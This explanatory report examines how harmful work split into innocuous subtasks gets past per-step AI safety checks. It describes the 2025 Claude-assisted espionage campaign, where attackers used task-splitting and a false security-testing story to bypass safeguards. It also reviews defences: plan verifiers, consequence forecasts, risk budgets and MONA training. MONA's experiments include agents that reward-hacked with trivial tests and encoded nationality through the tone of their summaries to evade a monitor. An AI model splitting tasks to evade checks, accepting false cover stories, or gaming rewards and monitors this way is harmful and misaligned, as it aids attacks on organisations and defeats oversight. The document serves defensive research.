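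Attackers had used task-splitting against real organisations before either benchmark appeared. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

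The attackers built a framework that divided each operation into small technical tasks, gave them to separate instances of Claude, tracked progress and combined the results. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate on its own. But the attackers also falsely told Claude that they worked for a security firm and had permission to test defences, so the case can't show what splitting alone would have achieved. Claude also acted as the coordinator that handed out the tasks, and it is hard to see how it could have cooperated in that role without some such story.

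Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in to make perhaps four to six decisions per campaign, such as whether to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, estimated that one operator with Claude did the work of a ten-person team.

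At its peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" in its summary and corrected this the next day. An automated check could keep up with several requests a second, but it wouldn't have helped much if each request looked legitimate.

Anthropic says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Graham testified that one of its automated systems triggered a human investigation within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive action. Mapping the operation and banning the accounts took another ten days. The attackers had spread the work over many accounts, which presumably made the pattern of activity harder to see. In effect, Anthropic caught them with an after-the-fact check that looked at more than one step, and by then some of the break-ins had succeeded.

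Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers down. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work or secrets that turned out to be public, so people had to verify its results. As in DecompBench, the model's lack of skill hindered some of the misuse that a safety check is supposed to stop.

### What critics said about the report

Security experts quickly questioned Anthropic's account, mostly over how much the AI had done by itself. Jacob Klein, who heads the company's threat intelligence team, conceded some of their criticism in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Klein said the hardest part was building the framework, which people did. A human also reviewed Claude's list of a target's systems before the next stage could begin.

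In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90% figure and described the operation as a hybrid of human direction and advanced automation. The percentage is hard to interpret because Anthropic's estimate doesn't make clear how to weigh an hour of automated scanning against a two-minute decision to attack.

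Others objected that nobody outside Anthropic could verify the story. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont noted that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited the company for disclosing the attack but asked how often people had intervened and how reliable the AI's output was. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, described many in the industry as underwhelmed for similar reasons.

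These criticisms mostly do not challenge the account of task-splitting. Mitrokotsa accepted that the attackers seem to have got past Claude's restrictions by splitting the work and presenting it as legitimate testing. Seun Ajao, a data scientist at Manchester Metropolitan University who also thought the autonomy was overstated, said the splitting was one of the details that "ring true". Dan Tentler, a security specialist quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, came closest to disputing it. He doubted that attackers could get more cooperation from AI models than other users do. The benchmark results make that cooperation more plausible, since ordinary commercial models completed most of the split tasks in several tests.

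Some evidence now comes from outside Anthropic too. In August, *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that researchers at Cisco's security group Talos had obtained attackers' own prompt logs. The logs showed that attackers got past safeguards by splitting tasks across sessions and by claiming to own the systems involved. Because the splitting again came with a false story, it is unclear how much each contributed.

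We can't estimate from cases like these how often agents carry out harmful tasks once they are split. Anthropic chose the cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) because they were notable and novel, and it cautions that they aren't typical. The record also leaves out operations that nobody detected, which are the ones where splitting worked best.

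## Who holds the whole plan, and checks that look ahead

The best reply to the splitting objection is that someone has to split the task. Before an agent can carry out six harmless-looking subtasks that add up to a theft, someone has to decide what the six are, and at that moment the whole plan exists in one place. A check that reads the goal or the reasoning behind the subtasks can reject the plan before the first subtask begins. Kaplan's network, in which agents set their goals in full view, depends on catching plans at this stage.

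Whether the reply works depends on who has the plan. A person outside the system may have it, or the AI may have it, written down or not. Or nobody may have a harmful plan, and the harm may come from a combination that no one thought about.

### When a person outside the system has the plan

In DecompBench, the benchmark of split office tasks, the agent saw only one subtask at a time and never the whole plan. If a subtask was to add a row to a table, adding a row was the agent's entire goal. A check could have read all of the agent's reasoning and internal activity without finding the harmful aim, because the agent was never given it. The reply therefore fails in this case.

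In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers' framework contained the plan, but Claude also coordinated part of the work. Claude therefore had goals that could have been checked, but they would have reflected the attackers' cover story about authorised security testing. A check on goals also has to establish whether the story behind a goal is true, which can't be determined from the goal's wording.

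### When the AI has the plan

The reply works best when the AI writes its plan down. Suppose that before opening the payroll file, the office agent writes that it wants the director's salary for a recruiter. A check can end the run there, even though opening the file and sending an email would each have passed on its own. The check may also get several chances. If the agent states its aim three times and the check has an independent 20% chance of missing each mention, it will miss all three less than 1% of the time.

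A check on reasoning can't reject a plan that the AI doesn't write down. Most models still have to reason in writing to solve hard problems, but a harmful plan can be simple. "Get the figure, then send it" is short enough to form without writing, even if carrying it out takes 200 actions. Training may also have rewarded a multi-step scheme so often that the model follows it without working anything out. In either case, the check can use only the actions and their likely effects.

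### When nobody intends the harm

An orchestrator is a model that turns a request into subtasks and hands them to other agents. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, a 2026 symposium paper by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, tested whether an orchestrator would, by itself, split an ordinary-sounding request into subtasks that are harmful in combination. In one scenario, a user wants board members to be able to see live customer figures on their own devices. The orchestrator plans three subtasks: fetch the customer records, convert them for a reporting tool and publish them to an outside workspace. Each subtask is routine, but together they send personal data outside the firm without the approval its policy requires.

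The paper assumes an insider who asks for this on purpose and then does nothing more. But a busy manager who had forgotten the approval rule could make the same request and get the same plan, so the results also bear on unintended harm. Checks on goals did badly. An input filter passed all 14 requests in the main test. Another check, which tested whether each subtask served the user's stated goal, correctly passed every subtask because they all served it.

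Ahad and colleagues measure how well a plan hides from per-step checks. Let *f*<sub>c</sub>(*T*<sub>i</sub>) be the suspicion score, from 0 to 1, that classifier *c* gives to subtask *T*<sub>i</sub>. The fragmentation score of a plan *P* is

FS(*P*) = 1 − (the highest *f*<sub>c</sub>(*T*<sub>i</sub>) for any subtask and any classifier).

A plan's score, FS(*P*), is 1 if no classifier finds anything suspicious in any subtask. If one classifier gives one subtask 0.9, the plan's score drops to 0.1. If the classifiers block at a threshold τ, a plan gets past them exactly when FS(*P*) > 1 − τ. This is the definition rearranged, though the paper presents it as a theorem.

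A scenario counted as a confirmed case only if it met five conditions: the request passed the input filter, the plan had a fragmentation score of 1, a more direct version of the request was rated clearly harmful, one language model gave the plan at least 4 out of 5 for breaking policy, and a second classified it as unsafe. Ten of the 14 scenarios (71%) met all five. With a smaller model as the orchestrator, only 36% did, partly because it often produced no plan, so a better planner seems to make this problem worse.

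The paper claims that no improvement to a per-subtask classifier can close the gap. That is true of some rules, as the payroll example shows, but the paper's own data suggest it is only partly true of these 14 plans. A language model that reasoned through each plan found that 13 had a violation that emerged only when the steps were combined. It also found that all 14 had a violation visible in a single step, usually the step that sent the data out. The two classifiers used as gates flagged none of the 42 subtasks, but a check with better judgement and no memory of earlier subtasks might have stopped several of the plans.

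The proposed defence adds one call to a language model after the orchestrator has written the plan and before any agent starts work. The model reads the whole plan to check whether the subtasks would together break a policy clause, and it must quote any clause it flags. Fixed rules also track data through the plan and raise an alarm if, for example, one subtask retrieves records in bulk and another sends its output outside the firm.

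Together, the verifier and the fixed rules caught all ten confirmed cases and raised no false alarms on eight harmless plans. The perfect detection rate means little, because the verifier's verdict helped decide which cases counted as confirmed. The fixed rules' result is more informative because they had no part in that decision. They flagged nine of the ten cases and none of the harmless plans. With only eight harmless plans, though, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 30%.

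Ahad and colleagues recommend rejecting a plan automatically only if the verifier's confidence is above 0.85, as it was for four of the ten plans. Borderline plans would go to a person, but a fast system would soon produce more of them than people could read.

### Checking a plan before it starts

A three-step plan is easy to read in full, but most agents don't have a complete plan when they begin. An office agent that answers payroll questions, for example, can't list its actions in the morning because they depend on what people ask. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes the trade-off. A check on the full plan can reject it before anything irreversible happens, but the plan has to be complete first. A check that runs alongside the agent can handle a plan that develops as the agent works, but it can't examine actions the agent hasn't yet generated.

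One answer is to give up flexibility. *Soteria* (2026) has a mode that runs only fully verified plans. In one example, an agent handling a cancellation tries to skip a required check. The system blocks the call and lists the actions available at that point, and the agent then takes the correct one. This mode suits work that follows a fixed procedure. For open-ended work, the system would have to verify a new plan whenever the agent learned something that changed the old one.

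*NEXUS* (2026) is less strict. It reads the planned tool use and can allow the plan, block it, ask the user to confirm it or ask the agent to revise it. In its evaluation, this worked when the danger was visible in the planned actions, their details, the permissions they needed or their side effects. If the plan is to send a summary to the address in a file, the danger may lie in an address nobody has read yet.

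Checks on whole plans therefore defend well against harm that an orchestrator creates by accident. They do little against an outsider who has already split the task, because each subtask arrives as a separate request with its own short, harmless plan.

### Judging a step by its likely consequences

A check can also predict what an action will probably lead to, without considering what the agent intends. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose this as one use of a "Scientist AI", a system that would learn to explain the world and answer questions about it, without goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is scientific director of LawZero, which is trying to build it.

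For each action an agent proposes, the guardrail would consider the plausible readings of its safety rules. For instance, a rule against sharing pay data might or might not cover a rounded average. The guardrail would then estimate the probability that the action violates at least one of those readings, and reject the action if the estimate is above a threshold. People would choose the threshold based on how much risk they will accept. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would adapt existing language models for this job, though they don't consider these fully reliable.

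In principle, this covers both unwritten plans and accidents, because the guardrail doesn't need to find an intention. But the forecast still depends in practice on what the agent intends. Opening the payroll file is almost certainly harmless if the agent will answer a manager next, but almost certainly harmful if it will write to a recruiter. The 2025 paper therefore leaves open whether a guardrail could guarantee safety around an agent that hides its goals.

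The forecast also depends on what information the guardrail is given. As a deliberate precaution, the Scientist AI keeps no memory between questions, because a lasting memory could help it develop goals. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes the aim as a "memoryless and state-less AI". The system has no record of earlier questions, so each question has to include any relevant history.

Suppose the office agent is about to email an unlabelled figure to someone outside the firm, and one such email in 2,000 gives away a salary. If the guardrail's question includes only the email, the best possible estimate of the chance of a leak is 0.05%, which passes a threshold of 0.1%. If the question also includes the trace, which shows that the agent has just looked up the director's pay, the estimate should be close to 100%. The same predictor can therefore serve as a memoryless check or as a sequence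 monitor, depending on whether the operator includes the trace.

An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), deals with uncertainty about how the world works. It assumes that one of several competing theories is correct. Averaging the theories' forecasts can hide the correct theory's warning if most of the others predict little risk. The paper instead proposes multiplying each theory's plausibility by the probability of harm it predicts, then using the forecast of the theory with the highest product.

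| Theory | Plausibility | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% | 0 |
| B | 30% | 1% | 0.003 |
| C | 10% | 50% | 0.05 |

In this example, the average forecast is 5.3%, but the cautious rule uses theory C's forecast of 50%. Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough independent data, the true chance of harm is no higher than the cautious rule's forecast, provided the correct theory is on the list. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough.

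Their worked example defines harm by the state of the world immediately after the action. By that definition, opening the payroll file would be safe, because an open file doesn't itself harm anyone. The mathematics allows other definitions, including the chance of harm at any later point, but a guardrail using that one has to predict many steps ahead.

### How well forecasts work today

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with current language models in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. In the main tests, the same model proposed each action and, in a separate role, forecast its consequences. In one version, the agent could ask for a forecast and was free to ignore it. In the other, a bad forecast blocked the action.

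On digital office work, blocking raised the safety score of all four agents tested, by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but cut task completion by as much as 8 points. Optional forecasts helped two of the agents and made the other two less safe. On simulated household tasks, blocking raised the share of tasks that Gemini 3.7 Flash completed safely from 20% to 33% and lowered it for the other three agents. Blocking also used 6.3 times as many tokens on the office work and about three times as many on the household tasks.

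Forecasts of distant risks were worse than forecasts of immediate ones, and several models missed many more risky cases when they had to predict beyond the current action. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because most actions are harmless and a model can classify those correctly without detecting any danger. Missing distant risks is a serious weakness against split tasks, where the danger is often several steps ahead.

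Some of the safety gain may not come from foresight, because an agent that gets very little done also breaks few rules. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the content of one agent's forecasts with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by 3.5 points while its task completion fell by 10.5. Reversing the forecasts gave a safety score of 90 and a completion score of only 14.

In the most relevant test for per-step checks, the researchers ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment and reported its actual effect instead of a forecast. The agent's safety score was 84.7, almost the same as the 85.1 it got with ordinary forecasts, and violations still occurred later in the trace. Accurate information about each action's immediate effect didn't make the whole run safe.

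*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by using a small neural network instead of a language model. The network keeps a running summary of the trace and gives each proposed action separate scores for immediate danger and for danger that is building up. In the paper's example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link. Training also treats the steps shortly before a known harmful action as risky, giving earlier steps less weight.

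DreamGuard takes 25 milliseconds per action and intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3% of unsafe long traces. In a live test, its safety rate was 72.9%, and the agent kept 90.4% of its usefulness. DreamGuard learns from examples of known dangers, so it may do worse on combinations unlike those in its examples.

### How small risks add up

Even if every forecast is correct, a threshold on single actions doesn't limit the risk of a whole task. Suppose a guardrail passes any action with up to a 0.1% chance of harm, and an agent takes 1,000 independent actions that are all exactly at the limit. The chance that at least one of them causes harm is

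1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If the actions are not independent, the total can be anywhere from 0.1%, if they all go wrong together, to 100%, if no two ever go wrong in the same run.

Most real actions are probably far below the limit. If 990 of the actions carry a risk of one in a million and only ten carry 0.1%, the total risk is about 1.1%. But an agent or a user who knows the threshold can exploit it. The guardrail would block a single action with a 10% chance of harm but pass 106 actions at 0.1% each, which together carry the same risk.

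Lowering the threshold is a crude solution because it might block a lot of ordinary work. To keep the total risk below 1% over 1,000 actions, each action's risk would have to stay below about one in 100,000. It would also be hard to check the guardrail's estimates. Showing with 95% confidence that a risk is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials in a row without harm.

### A risk budget for the whole task

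A risk budget instead sets one limit for the whole task and subtracts each action's estimated risk from what is left. A budget of 1% would cover 990 actions with a one-in-a-million risk each and nine with a 0.1% risk each, but would stop a tenth action with a 0.1% risk. This works even if the actions aren't independent, because the chance that at least one goes wrong is never more than the sum of their risks.

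Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*. It scores risk in points instead of probabilities, using fixed rules and a language model. For each proposed action, it samples several possible outcomes and takes a weighted average of the worst ones, so that many harmless outcomes don't mask a rare disaster. If that figure fits within the remaining risk budget, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the system rejects it and has the agent try something else. After about three failed attempts, the system gives a safe standard response and ends the task.

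Pan and colleagues tested this mainly against prompt injection, in which an attacker slips hostile instructions into a request or into material the agent reads. Across four models, attacks placed directly in the request succeeded 45% of the time, down from 77% with no defence. Performance on ordinary tasks didn't suffer. Without the budget, attacks succeeded 86% of the time, but that version seems to have had nothing left that could reject an action. The comparison therefore shows that some limit is necessary, but not that a shared budget works better than a separate threshold for each step.

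Removing the part of the system that models how risk carries over from one step to the next raised the attack success rate from 45% to 57%. Keeping track of earlier steps therefore seems to help, though none of these attacks was a harmful task that someone had split in advance.

Somebody also has to set the budget and divide it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) does this in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It allows less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of harm without human malice, split equally between scheming by the AI and mistakes, at 1 in 40,000 each. If 1 in 40,000 had to cover a task of 1,000 equally risky steps, each step would get 1 in 40 million. Nobody could test a guardrail to that precision, so a budget this strict would have to rest partly on theory.

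LawZero's more recent work also separates the two kinds of limit. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, use one threshold for each answer that the Scientist AI releases and another for the remaining risk of the whole deployment. They measure risk by how much releasing an answer raises the log-odds of harm, compared with withholding it. (The odds are the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm.)

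Small increases add up on this scale too. Suppose each answer may raise the log-odds by 0.01, which multiplies the odds by about 1.01, starting from the risk the previous answer left. A thousand answers could then multiply the odds by about 22,000, raising a risk of 1 in 10,000 to 69%.

However, the limit on the whole deployment defines which predictors count as dangerous, rather than acting as a running budget. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, assuming that such predictors are rare to begin with and that training doesn't strongly favour them. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or deliberate misuse by people, so it offers no protection against a user who splits up a harmful task.

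A running budget has a similar gap, because it can only add up the estimates it receives. If a guardrail without the trace assigns a 0.05% risk each to opening the payroll file and emailing a figure, the budget records a total risk of 0.1%, even though the leak is certain. With the trace, the guardrail would reject the email with or without a budget. Budgets are useful against many small risks that the guardrail estimates correctly, but much less useful against a combination it doesn't recognise.

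The point at which the budget resets also matters. If every task starts with a fresh 1%, someone who divides the work into ten tasks gets ten budgets, and the total risk can reach almost 10%. A single budget for each user would prevent this, but a busy, honest employee might use it up by midday.

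## Training that removes the reward for multi-step schemes

Plan checks, forecasts and risk budgets are all meant to catch a bad sequence that an agent is already inclined to produce. Developers can also change what the agent learns to produce, which matters because ordinary training can teach it to spread a bad strategy over several steps that each look fine.

### How later reward shapes early steps

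In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high total. An early step therefore gets credit for reward that arrives later. A chess program needs this to learn that giving up a pawn now can win the game later. But a step that only sets up a trick also gets credit if the trick later earns reward.

Suppose a firm trains its office agent to prepare the monthly payroll. The agent first writes a list of checks that the payroll must pass, and a reviewer scores the list. The agent then prepares the payroll and earns a reward for the share of checks the payroll passes.

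| What the agent writes first | Reward for the list | Reward for the payroll | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thorough list | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| An easy list | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The reviewer slightly prefers the thorough list, but ordinary training favours the easy one because its total reward is higher. Every item on the easy list is a valid check, and the payroll passes them all, so a per-step check might approve both steps.

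Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call it *multi-step* reward hacking if getting the reward requires at least two of the steps together.

### Rewarding steps instead of answers

An earlier proposal was to reward the way a system works instead of its results. Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), written for Ought, a research organisation that was building such systems. One of their examples is an AI that advises a business. Outcome-based training would reward its advice according to the firm's later returns, while process-based training would have it imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor in advance. Ought expected process-based training to help with work whose results nobody can measure yet, such as long-range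 forecasting, and eventually to prevent disasters caused by AI systems gaming their measures of success.

Researchers came to test step-by-step feedback mainly in mathematics. An outcome reward model predicts whether a solution's final answer is right, while a process reward model predicts whether each step is right. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They warned that the two probably agree more in mathematics than elsewhere, because a wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong.

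*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found that process supervision beat outcome supervision at every amount of data tried, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. In that comparison, a large reward model did the marking instead of people. The process-supervised model solved 78% of test questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* also claimed a safety benefit, since the method directly trains a model to write reasoning that people endorse.

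Later work has been more cautious. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) notes that it is hard to get a correct label for every step. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) leaves open whether the gains carry over to fields such as medicine and law, where errors are less clear-cut. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a study of small reasoning models, reports that feedback on each step encourages more careful reasoning but can also make training unstable and the reasoning needlessly long unless something constrains the solution as a whole.

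Step-level rewards alone don't prevent multi-step schemes. In the payroll example, the reviewer already scores the first step, and the easy list still earns more total reward. As long as training adds up the rewards across steps, the agent learns a process that both looks good and leads to a high final reward. Step-level rewards may then only make a bad process harder to notice.

### The change to the training objective

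MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At step *i*, let *s*<sub>i</sub> be the situation the agent faces, *a*<sub>i</sub> the action it takes and *r* the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximise

*r*(*s*<sub>i</sub>, *a*<sub>i</sub>) + E[γ *r*(*s*<sub>i+1</sub>, *a*<sub>i+1</sub>) + γ² *r*(*s*<sub>i+2</sub>, *a*<sub>i+2</sub>) + …].

E stands for the expected value, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. Myopic training keeps only the first term. That removes the credit for setting up a trick, but also the credit for useful preparation. MONA makes up for this with a second reward for the same step, so the agent maximises

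*r*<sup>I</sup>(*s*<sub>i</sub>, *a*<sub>i</sub>) + *r*<sup>A</sup>(*s*<sub>i</sub>, *a*<sub>i</sub>).

Here *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and *r*<sup>A</sup> is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's results. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer at the time.

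The change is simple to make. The developer cuts each recorded run into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward and trains on every step as if it were a complete task. In the payroll example, the agent still learns to prepare a payroll that passes its checks, but the reward for doing so doesn't count towards the list. The thorough list gets a reward of 0.9 and the alternative gets 0.8, so training favours the thorough list.

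Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this using a causal diagram. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of effects runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward credited to that action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such chains run through every later situation and reward, but under MONA they stop at the current situation and its two rewards. The agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step, but not by preparing to mislead anyone later.

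### Why the overseer need not spot the scheme

A monitor has to recognise a scheme to stop it, but the payroll reviewer only has to slightly prefer the thorough list to the easy one, without working out why an agent might write the easy one. David Lindner, one of the paper's lead researchers, gave a similar explanation to Filan (2025) in the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, saying that the steps that set up a hack usually look strange for the task, so even a puzzled overseer will tend to rate them lower.

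If the overseer rates both lists equally, training doesn't push the agent toward either, and its starting habits determine which one it chooses. Filan pressed this point, and Lindner replied that exact ties are unlikely because a human-like rater will usually prefer honest work at least slightly. Having that slight preference is much easier than detecting the scheme, but it is still required, because MONA will reinforce the setup step if the overseer happens to prefer it.

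Richard Ngo raised a related objection in 2020. To approve a step, an overseer has to imagine where it leads, and the imagined future can be misleading. Suppose an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer imagines a bestseller and approves, without realising that the finished book would be propaganda. Lindner accepts that an agent could score well this way but doubts that training would often find such a strategy. Filan adds that the risk is greatest with an overseer of middling foresight, who foresees the impressive result but not the bad route to it. An overseer who can't foresee the result has no reason to approve the early steps, and one who foresees both the result and the route will object.

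### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the two that used language models, both methods received the same feedback and differed only in whether later reward counted toward earlier steps.

The first setting resembles the payroll example. The agent, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a short programming problem, wrote ten tests and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. This score counted a tenth as much as the reward for the code. The researchers told the agent to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. They ran each method ten times.

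After about 500 training steps, the agent trained the ordinary way was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on tests it hadn't written. The MONA agent earned less reward but wrote better code. It had also tried easy tests during training, but MONA didn't reinforce them.

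The second setting is the most relevant to per-step checks, because a monitor read the agent's first step. The agent summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. In the artificial data, the applicant's nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

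0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4.

The ordinary agent scored higher than this, and its average penalty from the monitor stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones, then base its decision on the tone of the description. When the researchers changed only the stated nationalities, the ordinary agent's score dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the change didn't affect it.

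This is a clear case of steps that each pass the check but together form a violation. The monitor accepted the summaries, and the second step was just "accept" or "reject". No attacker had split the task, and the agent had no hidden scratchpad for planning. The agent learned the combination because training rewarded it.

The monitor didn't cause the concealment either. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the agent still used tone instead. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality openly.

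The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a simple game on a 4×4 grid with runs of up to 50 steps. The agent earns a point for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole, but a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera can push in both boxes. Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon, which is the number of steps of future reward the training counted. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single box as intended, but it blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. Adding random errors to the approval made the one-step agent less competent, but even with large errors, some horizon gave good performance without hacking.

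*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in a version with a neural network, ordinary training ended with reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA training ended with reward hacking in 0% of cases and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. These figures come from data that the original team released, so they confirm that team's analysis but are not an independent replication.

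In another test, the original team began MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent learned to stop. MONA therefore does more than keep an agent from discovering how to block the camera.

The experiments show convincingly that the mechanism works, but not how well it would work on a long, open-ended task. The researchers built the settings so that hacking would be easy to find and measure. Both language-model tasks had only two steps, and the only longer task was a toy game. The researchers also tried an auction game, expecting ordinary training to teach two agents to collude. The agents experimented with collusion but never settled on it, so the game couldn't show whether MONA would have prevented it.

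### Approval that depends on results

The protection disappears if the approval depends on what the action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by changing how they scored the loan summaries: they had a frozen model make a decision from each summary and used the result as the approval. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model would decide by the applicant's nationality without being told what it was.

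Developers can produce approval in several ways, and the safer ones restrict the agent more. The most cautious overseer approves a step only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. A less strict overseer judges whether the step looks likely to help the agent finish it, and the main experiments used this approach. An overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders might correctly forecast a high score without mentioning that the agent would get it by cheating. The least restrictive overseer runs the whole task and uses the final reward as approval, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

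A person can't rate every step of a large training run, so a practical system would probably need a model to supply the approval. Heath tested this in Camera Dropbox by training one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, then using the difference between their scores as the approval. The best run had no reward hacking, but the agent did what it was supposed to do only 11.9% of the time. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and attributes the failures to too little training. Because the agent so rarely did the intended task, the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

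### What it costs in performance

An agent trained with MONA won't learn strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't see. The standard example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a blunder would have trained the program not to play it.

MONA can still produce an agent that is better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals the reward an expert could expect after taking over from that point, an agent that maximises the MONA objective gets at least as much reward as the expert. This is possible because people can often recognise a good idea that they wouldn't have thought of. Lindner gives the example of research proposals, which are far easier to judge than to come up with.

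Nobody has measured how far such an agent could surpass its overseer. Filan suggests training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur-level player and seeing how much better than that player it becomes. The experiment would be informative because Go has an objective measure of skill, though training such programs still takes a lot of computing power.

The paper advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because developers could still notice and fix the reward hacks in those systems. When a commenter on the team's blog post asked why companies hadn't adopted the method, Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, said that ordinary training usually achieves a higher measured reward and that there was little serious hacking at the time (Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in *MONA*). Some agents now work for more than a day on a single instruction, so the advice is worth reconsidering.

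Farquhar and colleagues warn that if a developer uses a check's verdicts as a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent may learn to get past the check instead of learning to behave. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria. The warning already applies to anyone who runs per-step checks. Under MONA, disguising a violation earns the agent no later reward, though it could still increase its reward within a single step.

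### Byrnes's objections

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes criticised this approach in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, before it was called MONA. The essay discusses Holden Karnofsky's version, in which an AI thinks for a while without access to the outside world and then proposes a step. An auditor judges some of the proposals before anyone carries them out, and for each one judged, training adjusts only the thinking that led to it. Shah's team later confirmed that this is the same idea as theirs.

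Byrnes agrees that the method solves the problem it addresses. Ordinary training might reward an AI for small, unnoticed grabs for money or influence, which could then grow into large ones. This method wouldn't reward such grabs. The main objection is that the resulting AI might be unable to do anything important.

Individual steps can be hard to audit because the auditor lacks the AI's context. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a supplier what temperature it uses to temper the steel in its bolts. To reward this properly, the auditor must distinguish it from many similar questions that wouldn't help. This takes much of the knowledge the AI has built up during the project, so a good audit might mean redoing much of the work.

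Requests to gather information are even harder to judge. If the AI asks to buy a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure of a rule, the auditor can't tell whether it is unsure. Training therefore rewards requests that look informative to the auditor, whether or not the AI learns anything new from them. Byrnes also considers the loss of moves like Move 37 a serious drawback.

Shah answered a similar worry about usefulness in the blog post's comments. If an overseer approves a wrong click while an agent is booking a restaurant table, the overseer can see the history and should then approve going back, so the agent is somewhat inefficient but still useful. Shah would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page a click opens. Another commenter proposed that AI debaters argue over which of two steps is better, to help a human rater who can't follow a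 very long trace.

Filan points out that Lee Sedol thought hard about Move 37 instead of dismissing it, and that commentators began to understand the move once they saw it. Some of the strange openings that Go programs have discovered make sense when you look about ten moves ahead. A patient overseer might therefore approve many moves that no person would have suggested.

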